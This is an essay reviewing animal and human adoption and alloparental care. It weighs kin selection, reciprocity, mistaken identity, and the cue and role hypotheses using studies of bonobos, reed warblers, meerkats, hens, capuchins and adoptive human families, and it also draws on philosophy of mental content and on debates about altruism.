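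*Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* (Tokuyama, Toda and colleagues, 2021) describes two adoptions in the Congo. Marie, who already had two dependent daughters, took in a two-and-a-half-year-old named Flora, and Chio, a female in her fifties, took in a three-year-old named Ruby. Neither infant shared its adoptive mother's mitochondrial DNA, which offspring inherit from their mothers, so neither pair was related through the female line. Both infants were still alive at the last report, 18 and 12 months after their adoptions.

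Marie carried, nursed and shared food with Flora but did not treat her quite like a daughter. Marie was recorded grooming her elder daughter 53 times, her younger daughter 30 times and Flora 13 times. Flora was between the two daughters in age, so age doesn't easily explain why Marie groomed her least. Marie apparently could tell Flora from her own young and cared for her anyway. Tokuyama and colleagues attribute both adoptions to bonobos' strong attraction to infants and their tolerance of young animals and outsiders.

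### Whether nursing others evolves where it pays or where it is cheap

Comparing species can test whether the benefits or the drawbacks of allonursing better predict where it occurs. If helping relatives matters most, allonursing should be most common in species whose groups contain the closest kin. If the drawbacks matter most, it should be most common in species where nursing another infant takes little from the mother's own young.

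MacLeod and Lukas found evidence that allonursing is more common when it demands less of the mother. Among group-living mammals that do not breed cooperatively, females regularly allonurse in 21 of 32 species that bear litters (66%), but in only 16 of 51 that bear single young (31%). Mammals of a given size produce about the same total mass of offspring whether they have one or several, so each member of a litter takes a smaller share of the milk than a single offspring would. A mother with a small litter may also have milk to spare.

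Average relatedness within groups did not predict allonursing. Relatedness averaged 0.42 in the cooperative breeders and 0.17 in the other group-living species, but allonursing was, if anything, less common in the cooperative breeders.

Allonursing may still have benefits. Under Hamilton's rule, halving the cost has the same effect as doubling relatedness. Benefits to kin could explain why selection favours allonursing at all, while differences in cost determine which species do it. MacLeod and Lukas say they can't estimate the benefits from their results, and they had relatedness figures for only some species. Litter size is also an imperfect measure of cost. A female lying among mixed pups may find it harder to notice an unfamiliar pup or keep it away, so litters could make nursing the wrong pup and milk theft more common as well as less costly.

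Milk theft seems to be common. *Selfish Pups* reports 594 bouts of allonursing among free-ranging dogs. Pups started every bout, and the females ended most of them by refusing to continue. The female was related to the pups in eight of the nine family units where this happened, so a researcher who recorded only who nursed whom might have concluded that females were choosing to help kin.

Some evidence suggests that reindeer mothers reciprocate nursing, but calves stealing milk could produce a similar pattern. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity* (Engelhardt, Weladji and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,544 nursing bouts among three groups of semi-domesticated mothers in Finland. Relatedness between two mothers didn't predict how often one nursed the other's calf. In one of the three groups, mothers nursed another mother's calf more if she had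 nursed theirs more. Across all the groups, mothers whose calves got more milk from others also gave more to others' calves.

Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that a mother who has received help becomes more willing to help anyone. But in earlier work on this herd, calves usually tried to suckle from another mother while her own calf was suckling, which looks like theft. If a mother and calf spend more time in the middle of the herd, the mother might lose more milk to other calves and her calf might steal more from other mothers, even if the mother isn't responding to past help.

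### How the standard explanations fare

| Adopters | Kin selection | Reciprocity | Practice | Mistaken identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red squirrels | Fits all five adoptions | Unlikely, as adults barely interact | Untested | Unlikely, as adopters favoured relatives' young |
| Kangaroos | No sign of it | Two swaps, but the mothers rarely associated | Unlikely, as only one was a young first-time mother | Likely |
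| Vampire bat | No | Possible | Untested | Very unlikely |
| Dolphin | Unlikely | No sign of it | Possible | Unlikely, as she probably had no calf |
| Bonobos | Not through the female line | No sign of it | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Kin selection explains the squirrel adoptions well, but not the others unless researchers have missed close relatives. The same infant can receive care from both kin and non-kin. *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non-Kin Leopardesses*, by Silva, Wattegedera and Piyasena, describes two orphaned leopard cubs in Sri Lanka. Their mother's sister looked after them for two and a half months. Another female, who wasn't closely related and had cubs of her own, then adopted one of them.

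Reciprocity doesn't easily explain the adoption of orphans, because a dead mother can't return a favour, although the adoptee might do so later. This is plausible for the vampire bat, since the pup was female and adult females of this species feed unrelated companions. It is less plausible for the bonobos, because young females usually leave their group before they mature, and Flora and Ruby would then have little chance to become their adoptive mothers' allies.

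The idea that females adopt to practise mothering fits the dolphin best. She may have learned something useful for raising her own first calf, even though her care was apparently too poor to keep this one well fed. Practice is a weaker explanation for Marie and Chio, because Marie had already raised two infants at once and Chio was probably past menopause.

Chio was also too old to lose future offspring by adopting. Selection against adopting at her age would have been weak, since the main things she could lose were her own comfort and any help she might otherwise have given to relatives.

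That leaves misdirected care as the explanation for most of the unrelated cases, and it doesn't require the carer to mistake the infant for her own. The kangaroos may have accepted the wrong young by accident, as the acceptance threshold model would allow. But a female that nurses a strange infant alongside her own can compare the two. In *Evidence of Allomaternal Nursing across One-Male Units in the Yunnan Snub-Nosed Monkey*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2012) report that a monkey nursed a lost five-month-old alongside her own infant, and that the lost infant later returned to its mother. They suggest that the hormones released while she nursed her own infant made her tolerate the other. If so, a mother can recognise that an infant isn't hers and still be drawn to care for it.

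### Telling an error from a benefit that nobody has measured

Researchers often conclude that care is misdirected after finding no benefits, but they may have overlooked a benefit or measured the wrong thing. In *Cryptic kin discrimination during communal lactation in mice favours cooperation between relatives*, Green, Franco and colleagues (2023) studied eight pairs of sisters and eight pairs of unrelated house mice that nursed their litters in shared nests. The two kinds of pair raised similar numbers of pups of similar weight, so those measures alone would have suggested that relatedness didn't matter.

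But the researchers had also measured how much each mother ate and added a different harmless chemical label to each mother's food to trace her milk in the pups. Mothers sharing a nest with an unrelated female ate 32% more for each of their own pups than mothers sharing with a sister. In both kinds of nest, pups got about 3% more milk from their own mother than her share of the food eaten would predict. Sisters had also grown up together, so familiarity may explain some of the difference in how much mothers ate.

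Other benefits may appear only years later. Beissinger and Berg (2024), in *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, followed green-rumped parrotlets in Venezuela for 27 years. When a father died, a new male usually paired with the widow. Of 110 stepfathers, 52 neither attacked nor abandoned her chicks. Half of these 52 nested with the widow again, and stepfathers in general started breeding younger than their competitors. In a one-season study, the 52 males' tolerance and care would have looked like misdirected parenting.

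Even so, 57% of the stepfathers that attacked the chicks also nested with the widow later, and they had about as many offspring with her as those that spared the chicks. Stepfathers benefited from pairing with the widow, but sparing her chicks brought no detectable further benefit. To show that adoption itself benefits the adopter, researchers must compare adopters with animals that had the same opportunity and refused.

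Some mammals that adopt might gain a similar benefit. *A Unique Case of Adoption in Golden Snub-Nosed Monkeys* describes a mother who nursed an unrelated infant alongside her newborn. Genetic tests showed that the adopted infant's father was the dominant male of her unit, whereas her newborn's father was an outsider. Caring for the dominant male's offspring might have made him more tolerant of her newborn. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing how dominant males treat females that do and don't adopt.

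Researchers could look for evidence in the dolphin by checking whether females that have cared for an orphan lose fewer of their own first calves than other new mothers do, and in the vampire bat by checking whether adopted pups grow up to feed their adopters more than they feed other familiar females.

Adoption is so rare in kangaroos that such comparisons take a long time. Of the 11 adopters, nine (82%) raised a large pouch young the following year, compared with the usual 53%, but with so few animals the difference was not statistically significant. If adopting raised the chance only to 63%, researchers would need about 380 adopters and as many comparable females that hadn't adopted to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. At 11 adoptions every six years, finding that many adopters would take about two centuries.

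Keepers already move pouch young between captive kangaroos, so an experiment could test the error explanation more directly. Keepers could place some young straight into a new mother's pouch and let other mothers sniff the young first, with and without a disturbance. If mothers accepted young that weren't their own mainly when they had no chance to check, mistaken identity would explain the wild adoptions well. If they also accepted them after a calm inspection, that acceptance would need another explanation.

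## Whether care follows what the young need

Adoption alone can't distinguish between the cue and role hypotheses, because an orphan nearly always gives infant cues and needs care at the same time. Care that rises and falls with hunger doesn't distinguish between them either, because hungry young usually beg more.

Researchers can pull signal and need apart in four ways:

- Add the signal without the need, by playing begging calls to parents whose chicks are no hungrier than before.
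- Create a need that the young don't signal, such as a danger they haven't noticed.
- Make young sound older or younger than they are, and see whether care changes to suit the false age.
- Watch what carers do with a foreign infant whose needs differ from those of their own young.

The first test can be inconclusive because begging is often a parent's best evidence of need. It is informative when the parent also has evidence that the chicks are not hungry, or when the false begging lasts long enough for the parent to notice that something is wrong.

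### Begging that no chick produced

Some of that contrary evidence comes from long-tailed tits in Sheffield. In *An Experimental Test of the Information Model for Negotiation of Biparental Care*, Meade, Nam and colleagues (2011) hid earphones in the birds' domed nests, or a small speaker beside the entrance once the chicks were older. They played extra begging calls whenever one parent came alone to feed the chicks. The tests lasted about half an hour and covered 29 nests with chicks 3–5 days old, 23 with chicks 7–8 days old and 14 with chicks 10–13 days old. At all three ages, parents fed the chicks roughly two to three more times an hour.

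Filming at other nests showed that, at the middle age, a parent could see about 81% of the chicks' heads and only about 44% of the brood was visibly begging. The parents therefore had a fairly good view of chicks that were no hungrier than before, yet they still worked harder when they heard more calls. However, the chicks they couldn't see might have been the noisy ones, and half an hour is not long to notice a mismatch.

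Their partners also brought more food, although they never heard the recordings and only the males clearly did so in the first few days. When the chicks were 7–8 days old, the partners sped up. Meade and colleagues had expected them to slow down at that stage, because they could judge the brood for themselves and the other parent was already doing more. Apparently a tit treats its partner's effort as a sign of what the brood needs, so a false signal heard by one parent can mislead both.

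A longer test gave a different result. In *Strategic adjustment of parental care in tree swallows*, mothers heard recorded begging for much of a day but fed their chicks more only during the first two hours. The role hypothesis predicts this tapering once a parent finds that the chicks are full, but animals also stop responding to almost any sound that goes on long enough. Switching to a new recording after two hours would help separate the two explanations, because mothers that had merely got used to the first recording should start feeding their chicks more again.

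Some parents don't bring more food when they hear extra begging. For *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings*, Li Tian and colleagues played barn swallows in northeastern China an hour of begging by either swallow or cuckoo nestlings, through a speaker within 30 centimetres of the nest. The swallow calls had no consistent effect. Males brought less food when they heard cuckoo calls than when they heard swallow calls or nothing, and females did so for the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers. The role hypothesis can explain why parents ignored begging that their chicks hadn't produced, but not why they fed the chicks less than usual, since the chicks needed as much food as before. Perhaps the strange sound made the swallows wary of the nest.

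### A big chick with a small voice

The best test of the two hypotheses in feeding examined how a cuckoo chick gets enough to eat. Reed warblers bring a single common cuckoo chick about as much food as they would bring four of their own. The cuckoo needs that much because it is far larger than a warbler chick, so the warblers might be responding to its size, hunger or noise.

Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick, which is about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed it at about the rate they would feed one small warbler chick, so its size didn't bring it more food, and presumably neither did its appetite. When the researchers played the begging calls of either a cuckoo chick or a whole warbler brood through a loudspeaker beside the chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would have fed a cuckoo chick.

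| Young in the nest | Begging calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | about 0.3 |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | about 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | about 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | about 5.6 |

This experiment provides both of the missing comparisons. The warblers brought little food to a chick with a large need but a weak signal, and brought more when a loudspeaker added the signal, although the chick itself had not changed. The extra food met a real need, but the warblers brought it only because of the added signal.

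Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that the team had wanted to know whether cuckoos have a special trick, but that the cuckoos turned out to use the rules by which warbler chicks and parents already communicate. Warbler parents normally combine the area of open mouths they see with the rate of calling they hear, which together indicate hunger more accurately than either does alone. A lone cuckoo can show only one mouth, so it compensates by calling faster.

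Sharing food with siblings is probably one reason ordinary chicks don't call faster, even if doing so would bring more food to the nest. Suppose extra calling uses as much energy as one insect an hour provides, and the parents respond by bringing three more insects an hour. A cuckoo that eats all three gains two. A chick in a brood of four gets on average only three-quarters of an insect, so it loses a quarter, while its silent siblings each gain three-quarters. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how begging can remain a fairly reliable guide to hunger in ordinary broods. If it does, parents that respond to begging will usually meet their chicks' needs too.

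It is harder to say how closely parents match food to need. Kilner's team had one equation linking a chick's need to its begging and another linking begging to the parents' feeding. Kilner told Sridhar that the two equations can't be combined to test whether parents supply exactly what chicks demand, because they use different units.

### Meerkats that feed by ear

Adult meerkats in a group bring food to the pups that follow them as they forage. They stop once the young can find their own food, as the role hypothesis predicts. In *Why do meerkat pups stop begging?*, Madden, Kunc and colleagues (2009) tested whether the adults had noticed that the young no longer needed help. They played pups' begging calls to groups where begging had ended, and the adults started bringing food again.

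The team also recorded the same animals at 40–60 days old and again at 100–120 days. When they played the two sets of calls at the same rate, adults gave less food in response to the calls recorded at the later age. Madden and colleagues think that growing meerkats lose the ability to make a sound that stimulates feeding. If so, the young stop getting help from adults partly because their voices change, at about the age when they can manage without it.

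Adults also give older pups live prey more often. The science writer Susan Milius describes an analysis of more than 2,000 times adults gave pups prey. About 65% of the prey given to the youngest pups was alive, compared with almost 90% for the oldest. This gives pups practice with dangerous food as they become able to handle it. After three days of being fed live scorpions with their stings removed, all the pups tested could subdue a new one, whereas two-thirds of pups fed hard-boiled egg instead let it escape.

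*Teaching in Wild Meerkats* (Thornton and McAuliffe, 2006) describes the way adult meerkats give prey to pups as teaching. The adults responded to the pups' age, which they judged from calls, rather than to their skill, though the care looks as if it follows each pup's changing needs. When the researchers played the calls of older pups to a group with young ones, the adults delivered more of their prey alive. When the researchers played young pups' calls to a group with older ones, the adults killed more of the prey first.

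A defender of the role hypothesis could reply that the adults were misinformed. A foraging meerkat often hears pups it can't see, so a young-sounding call is good evidence that a young pup is nearby. This reply is reasonable for a single delivery. A stronger test would continue the false calls while the adults watched real pups repeatedly lose live prey. If the adults kept bringing live prey, they would be following the calls even after seeing the pups lose it.

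Parents in other species may rely less on begging as their young grow up. *Begging and parental allocation in fledgling dippers* notes that young birds often keep begging for food after they have become better at finding it and need less. Parents can respond by taking longer to return or by ignoring how hard the young beg. A parent that ignored begging intensity would have a way of telling that begging no longer matched need, or at least a rule for when to disregard it.

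### Hens that know more than their chicks

Feeding experiments mostly favour the cue hypothesis. The best evidence against it concerns danger. In *Avian maternal response to chick distress*, Edgar, Lowe and colleagues (2011) separated 14 domestic hens, one at a time, from their chicks with a clear screen. In one condition, a one-second puff of air hit the chicks every 30 seconds for ten minutes. In others, the puffs hit the hen, made noise without hitting the hen or chicks, or were absent.

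When the puffs of air hit the chicks, the hens' average heart rate rose from 287 to 305 beats a minute. They stood alert 58% of the time, up from 40%, and halved the time they spent preening. They clucked to the chicks about 9% of the time, compared with under 2% before. The noise alone had no such effect. Puffs aimed at the hen made her more alert too, but they didn't significantly raise her heart rate or set off the clucking.

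The chicks gave few distress calls, and how much they called was unrelated to how much the hen did. But the hen could see them through the screen, so she may have responded to a flinch. In a follow-up, *Protective mother hens*, Edgar, Paul and Nicol (2013) addressed this by giving hens and chicks different information. The hens learned to expect air puffs in certain surroundings. Within each brood, some chicks had learned the same thing, some the opposite and some nothing.

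The hens called and walked more and preened less when they had reason to think the chicks were in danger, regardless of how the chicks reacted. This is close to a pure case of need without signal, since the hens were responding to their own knowledge of the place. But they showed the change in body temperature associated with stress only when the chicks' expectations matched their own. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* concludes that hens use both their own assessment and their chicks' signs of stress.

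*No Evidence for Emotional Empathy in Chickens Observing Familiar Adult Conspecifics* reports that, in a similar experiment, hens showed no comparable response when they watched adult companions get puffed instead of chicks. This suggests that the hens watching chicks were not simply afraid of puffs, whoever was at risk. However, all the chicks made more distress calls in the surroundings that the hen had learned to fear. She may have alarmed them, which would make it harder to tell whether she was responding to the chicks or they were responding to her.

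These hens clucked and paced. This was a modest kind of care, but it may have been useful, since chicks go back to preening and pecking sooner after a fright if their mother is with them. Hens also seem to correct their chicks' diet. Edgar and colleagues cite an experiment in which mothers changed their feeding display when their chicks appeared to be eating food the hens had reason to think unpalatable.

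Parents may rely on signals for hunger because they can learn about it only from what the chick does. They may rely on their own judgement for danger because an experienced adult may recognise a hawk or a bad piece of food before the chick does. A mother that waited for her chicks to notice a hawk would lose more of them. On this view, both hypotheses describe part of what a parent does, and the role hypothesis describes it better wherever the parent knows more than the young.

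### The howler infants of Jicarón

Young male capuchins on Jicarón Island, off the Pacific coast of Panama, carried infants of another species for days without meeting the infants' most urgent need. Zoë Goldsborough and her colleagues reported the case in *Current Biology* in 2025. They had been running camera traps on the island since 2017 to study a group of white-faced capuchins that use stone tools.

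On 26 January 2022 a camera recorded a young male capuchin carrying an infant howler monkey. *These capuchins are abducting babies from howler monkeys* (Vernimmen, 2025) reports that another male, almost fully grown and named Joker by the researchers, had the same infant the next day and kept it until at least 3 February. By May he had carried four infants. The cameras then recorded no more cases for about five months, and the researchers attributed the behaviour to one eccentric animal. But from September, four other young males were carrying howlers too.

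Five capuchins carried at least 11 howler infants over 15 months, each infant for up to nine days. All the infants were less than four weeks old. The cameras never recorded a capuchin taking one, but adult howlers called from nearby trees and the infants called back, so the capuchins had almost certainly stolen them rather than found them abandoned.

The infants clung to their carriers' backs or bellies while the capuchins travelled and cracked nuts, but got no milk. According to Goldsborough, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Monkey-Nappers! A Group of Capuchin Monkeys Caught on Camera* (2025), the infants seen to die had clung on until they were too weak, after which the capuchins sometimes carried them in a hand. The cameras recorded four deaths, and the researchers suspect that none of the 11 infants survived.

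Joker, the first capuchin to carry howler infants, was gentler than his imitators. Popular Science's *Capuchin monkeys kidnap baby howler monkeys, shocking scientists* reports that he showed no aggression towards the infants and once seemed to embrace one. The later carriers sometimes swatted and nipped the infants, and used stone tools with little regard for their safety. None of the infants had visible injuries.

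The researchers found no benefit to the capuchins from carrying the infants. The capuchins didn't eat them or play with them, according to the Max Planck Society, and carrying one brought no extra attention from the group. Carriers seemed, if anything, to attract more aggression. Goldsborough and her colleagues describe the habit as a fad that spread by social learning, on an island where the capuchins have no mammalian predators and plenty of spare time. The researchers filmed until July 2023 and don't yet know whether the habit continued.

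Goldsborough thinks that Joker, a capuchin, may have started carrying howler infants out of a misdirected urge to care, and that the other capuchins copied the carrying without sharing the motive. If so, only the first few cases are evidence about infant cues, because the capuchins that copied the behavior were responding mainly to other capuchins.

The infants' starvation doesn't show whether the males detected their hunger, because males can't produce milk. The comparison with the marmoset that capuchins adopted in Brazil doesn't show that females are better at judging need either, because the marmoset was old enough to need little or no milk. A female without milk would also have been unable to feed a two-week-old howler.

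The males could have let the infants go. At least two infants tried to leave while howlers were calling nearby, but the capuchins took hold of them again. A carer that responded to need might be expected to loosen its grip when an infant struggled towards its mother, although this assumes that a capuchin can work out what the infant is trying to do. It would not need to understand this to keep hold of something small that clings.

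Male capuchins' behaviour towards infants of their own species helps to explain how the males on Jicarón could be interested in infants without providing for them. Susan Perry, who has studied capuchins in Costa Rica for decades, told Vernimmen that males often try to steal capuchin infants and seem very pleased when they succeed, until the infant gets hungry and cries for milk. They then tend to abandon it, and its mother or another female relative, who is usually close by, collects it. Another capuchin researcher, Katharine Jack, told Popular Science that such episodes nearly always last less than about 20 minutes. In a capuchin group, a male's interest in infants does little harm even if he never notices what they need, because a female soon takes over. On Jicarón, the howler infants had no capuchin mother to collect them, and their own mothers couldn't take them back.

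Carrying can also continue after an infant no longer needs care. Joker carried two of the infants for at least a day after they died. *Camera Traps Document Infant Corpse Carrying Behaviour in Multiple Unhabituated Chimpanzee Populations* describes a female chimpanzee that carried a dead infant for 26 days, by which time her genital swelling indicated that her fertile cycle had resumed. Her behaviour counts against the role hypothesis, unless she didn't know that the infant was dead. It also gives little support to the cue hypothesis, since a corpse has lost most of an infant's cues. She may have stayed attached to that particular infant, whatever had first drawn her to it.

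### What a frog's snap is about

Warblers feed a cuckoo chick in response to its rapid begging, and this response evolved because rapid begging usually came from a hungry brood. One could describe it as a response to rapid begging, in which case it works as it should when a cuckoo calls, or as a response to a hungry brood, in which case the cuckoo has fooled the warblers. Further experiments may not settle which description is right.

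Philosophers have argued over the same question using frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its view, because cells in its visual system respond to them. Most such things in a pond are insects, but a frog in a laboratory will also snap at pellets. Philosophers disagree about whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake, which depends on whether the frog's inner state represents "food" or only "small, dark, moving thing".

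Ruth Millikan's *Biosemantics* (1989) looks at the parts of the animal that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing kept the frog's ancestors alive only when there was food to swallow. On her account, the signal therefore represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is wrong about what is there.

Karen Neander, in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), looks instead at what the detecting system evolved to respond to. Biologists explain how toads and frogs recognise prey by citing cells that respond to size, shape and movement, not to nutritional value as such. The state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, which the pellet is. The animal has been unlucky, but it has perceived the pellet correctly. Neander's account still allows for errors, such as when a brain-damaged toad snaps at an object of the wrong shape.

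Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't settle whether frogs target insects or small dark moving things. In a pond where nearly all small dark moving things are insects, frogs that catch one also catch the other, and they leave the same number of descendants however we describe their prey.

Millikan's approach, which is meant to tie the content of a response to the young rather than to their signals, fits the role hypothesis more naturally, but it may also tie that content to kinship. Feeding hungry chicks helped a warbler's ancestors leave descendants only when the chicks were their own. The warbler's response should therefore represent "my hungry brood", and feeding a hungry orphan would be as much of a mistake as feeding a loudspeaker.

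Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) suggests where such reasoning might stop. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet can draw them up into that water. Dretske thought there may be no fact about whether so simple a creature detects safe water or only magnetic north. An animal that can detect the same thing in several ways is different, particularly if it can learn new ones. No fixed list of sensations then covers everything that triggers its response, and what those occasions have in common is the external thing it detects.

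If Dretske is right, the answer varies between animals, and even between responses in the same animal. A hen that learns that one place is dangerous for her chicks could learn the same about another, even though no single sight or sound is common to all such places. Her response is therefore plausibly about the danger to her chicks. A meerkat that starts feeding again because it hears a young voice has shown much less flexibility, though further experiments might reveal more.

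The dispute between Millikan and Neander doesn't affect the reed warbler results. The two could predict the same visits by a warbler to a cuckoo and still disagree about whether those visits are errors. The cue and role hypotheses concern what makes care increase, decrease or stop, and the result with the blackbird chick and the loudspeaker supports the cue hypothesis under either theory of content.

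### Concern for the young or for the parent's own feelings

A parent that correctly detects what its young need might help because it wants them to do well. Or it might want only to feel good itself, and help because their distress is unpleasant to it and their comfort is pleasant. Psychological hedonism is the view that all motives are ultimately of this second kind.

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in *Unto Others* (1998) that evolution is unlikely to have produced purely hedonistic parents, which help their young only to gain pleasure or avoid pain. Selection favors parents that help their young when they need it. A parent that cares about its young directly will help when it notices the need, whereas a hedonistic parent will help only if noticing the need also produces a feeling that motivates it. Since feelings are unlikely to track the welfare of the young perfectly, this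 extra step makes care less reliable.

Suppose a parent notices 90% of its young's needs. If it always acts on a direct desire to help, it helps in 90% of cases. If it acts only when it feels distress, and noticing a need causes distress 95% of the time, it helps in 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases. The direct desire loses this advantage if it too works only 95% of the time. A parent with both motives then helps more often than a parent with either alone. If the two fail independently, it helps in 0.9 × (1 − 0.05²), or about 89.8%, of cases.

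Sober and Wilson argue that a mixture of motives is more likely than pure hedonism. They add that a parent's direct desire for its young to do well shouldn't need much new machinery or energy, because even a hedonistic parent must track how its young are doing.

Stephen Stich replied in *Evolution, Altruism and Cognitive Architecture* (2007) that selection could have made a self-interested parent as reliable as Sober and Wilson's altruist. Such a parent helps because it believes helping will make it feel better, and it might come to doubt this after some bad experiences. But psychologists think that some of the information we use in seeing or in understanding grammar is largely cut off from whatever else we know. If the belief that helping brings relief were cut off in the same way, the parent would never reconsider it and would keep helping, though its ultimate aim was its own comfort.

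Stich's point seems right, although he describes only a possible design and gives no evidence that any parent has it. Sober and Wilson needed to show that a hedonistic design would be less reliable, and the one Stich describes wouldn't be. One could object that a state so cut off from evidence is hardly a belief, and that a parent driven by it isn't really pursuing its own pleasure. That would make it harder to call the parent selfish, but it wouldn't show that the parent cares about its young for their own sake.

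Both sides discuss creatures with beliefs and desires, and it is unclear how many of the animals described here have them in the relevant sense. Even so, behaviour can more easily provide evidence against direct concern than for it. The male capuchins that Perry describes hold on to an infant while it is pleasant to have and drop it when it cries, much as Sober and Wilson would expect of a carer that acts only for its own pleasure. A mother that stays with a crying infant might do so out of concern for it, or because she cannot feel better until the crying stops.

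## Human adoption as care for a child known to be unrelated

People who adopt a stranger's child know that the child isn't their own, whereas a kangaroo with the wrong young in her pouch may not. Segal, Li and colleagues (2015) report in *Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children?* that 59% of recently adopted children in the United States were biologically unrelated to their adopters. Mistaken identity can't explain this care, so the adoptions count against the hypothesis that care strictly follows kinship.

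Some mechanisms that evolved for kin may still operate, however, when people know that a child is unrelated. In Taiwan under Japanese rule, many families adopted a small girl and raised her alongside the son she was to marry. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, cite evidence that these women had fewer children than women who married outside the household. The usual explanation is that growing up together makes people sexually averse to each other, which normally prevents incest. These couples knew they weren't brother and sister but seem to have reacted partly as if they were. Living with an infant might similarly produce parental attachment in someone who knows the child is unrelated.

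Adoption also looks puzzling as a product of evolution. Discover's *The Adoption Paradox* cites Richard Dawkins's description of it as a "double whammy", because adopters not only fail to increase their own reproductive success but also increase someone else's. The first problem applies less to people who can't have children. Jones (2009) reports in *Who Adopts?* that American women who had used infertility services were ten times more likely to have adopted than women who had not. If a couple can't have children, adopting takes nothing from children of their own, so the cost in Hamilton's rule may be small, as it was for the red squirrels that had lost their litters. The couple could still have helped nieces and nephews instead.

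### Humans as cooperative breeders

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that readiness to care for other people's children is an old human trait. In Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents*, she suggests that mothers among our ancestors in Africa may have begun sharing the care of their infants about 1.8 million years ago. A mother with help could wean each child earlier and have the next one sooner, and her children were more likely to survive. Edge's *Alloparenting*, which draws on Hrdy's work, reports that in some foraging societies up to twenty people look after a baby in a day, and that some of them nurse it.

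Chimpanzee, gorilla and orangutan mothers stay in contact with their infants almost constantly for the first six months. Other females want to hold the babies, but the mothers won't let them. If our ancestors behaved the same way, the attraction to infants already existed, and shared care required mothers to trust others with their babies.

In about 20% of primate genera, mothers share care and others feed the infants at least a little, though often this is only a brief nursing. According to Hrdy, among other primates only marmosets and tamarins combine shared care with extensive feeding by helpers, as humans do. In these small South American monkeys, adult males carry the infants for most of the day and lose weight doing so, and helpers give up even prized prey to the young. Their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 35 million years ago, so the resemblance almost certainly evolved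 separately. Similar demands may therefore have produced similar care, but the comparison rests on only two evolutionary events.

Hrdy also cites experiments in which marmosets and tamarins gave food to animals in the next cage, including nonrelatives, far more readily than chimpanzees did. The tamarin evidence is weak. It came from Marc Hauser's laboratory at Harvard, and in 2012 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Hauser had committed misconduct in other research, some of it on tamarins. In 2009 Katherine Cronin and her colleagues reported that cotton-top tamarins did not donate food to their long-term mates. The wider claim in the Edge essay is that the amount of alloparental care in a primate species is the best single predictor of costly help for unrelated individuals. Even if that is right, the correlation doesn't show that shared care produced the generosity.

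Some anthropologists reject the label "cooperative breeder" for humans. Usually only one female breeds in a marmoset group, whereas women in the same community have children at the same time. Barry Bogin, Jared Bragg and Christopher Kuzawa argued in 2014 that human child care differs from that of other species because marriage and culturally defined kinship organise it. The dispute is partly over words, since humans would easily meet the threshold proposed by Ben Mocha and colleagues, which requires only that helpers regularly meet some of the young's needs.

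Relatives still do much of the helping. Segal and colleagues cite a study of Efe foragers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which kin were more than twice as likely as non-kin to care for a child, and siblings and fathers more than 17 times as likely. Hrdy's account can explain why people can respond to a stranger's child, but that ability may therefore have evolved mainly because it helped relatives.

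### Comparing adoptive and genetic parents

In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared how much adoptive and other parents invested in their children, using a national survey of about 13,000 American first-graders, 161 of whom lived with two adoptive parents. The adoptive parents invested more, partly because they had higher incomes and more education. Segal and colleagues explain that the two groups invested similar amounts after adjustment for those differences, though adoptive parents still did some things more often with their children, such as playing games and building things.

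Hamilton, Cheng and Powell suggested that adoptive parents compensate for the missing biological tie and for the stigma attached to it. But people who adopt have also usually gone to great trouble to become parents, and agencies screen them, while genetic parents include people who never planned to have a child. Equal care in the two groups therefore doesn't prove that relatedness is irrelevant. As an invented example, suppose genetic parents in general provide 100 units of care, a strong wish for a child adds 15, and the lack of a genetic tie takes away 10. Adoptive parents would then provide 105 units, and a survey would suggest that relatedness made no difference or even reduced care.

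Fertility treatment helps to separate these influences.

| How the mother acquired the child | Genetically related to her | She carried the pregnancy | Deliberate effort to have a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception without treatment | Yes | Yes | Varies |
| IVF with the couple's own egg and sperm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Embryo donation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adoption of a stranger's child | No | No | Yes |
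| Through a partner | No | No | Usually not |

Segal and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which mothers who had used IVF or donor sperm were warmer and more involved than mothers who had conceived without treatment. Adoptive parents were generally similar to parents who had used treatment, but adoptive mothers were less warm than IVF mothers. Either relatedness or pregnancy could explain that last difference.

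Comparing IVF with embryo donation isolates relatedness better, because both groups of mothers have sought treatment and been pregnant. A study of 21 embryo-donation families found no difference in the quality of parenting. However, with 21 such families, a study has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.6 standard deviations or more, however many IVF families are included. The result makes a large effect of relatedness unlikely but can't rule out a modest one.

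### Adopted and genetic children in the same family

Researchers can also control for differences between families by comparing siblings. Pontikos (2009), in *parental investment on adopted children*, reproduces the abstract of such a study by Kyle Gibson, who examined American households with both adopted and genetic children. Parents invested more in the adopted children, especially in their education and personal lives. The adopted children nevertheless completed fewer years of school and were more likely to divorce, to have been arrested, and to need treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Gibson concluded that parents gave more to adopted children because the children needed more help.

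This is what the role hypothesis predicts. The parents could have given the same money and attention to their genetic children, but they apparently gave more to the children who needed more. The adopted children may have asked for more, as a begging chick does, but need is at least as good an explanation, because a parent can learn about an arrest or a failed school year without the child asking for help. Pontikos suggests that bad experiences before adoption, genetic background, or a mismatch between parent and child could explain the poorer outcomes.

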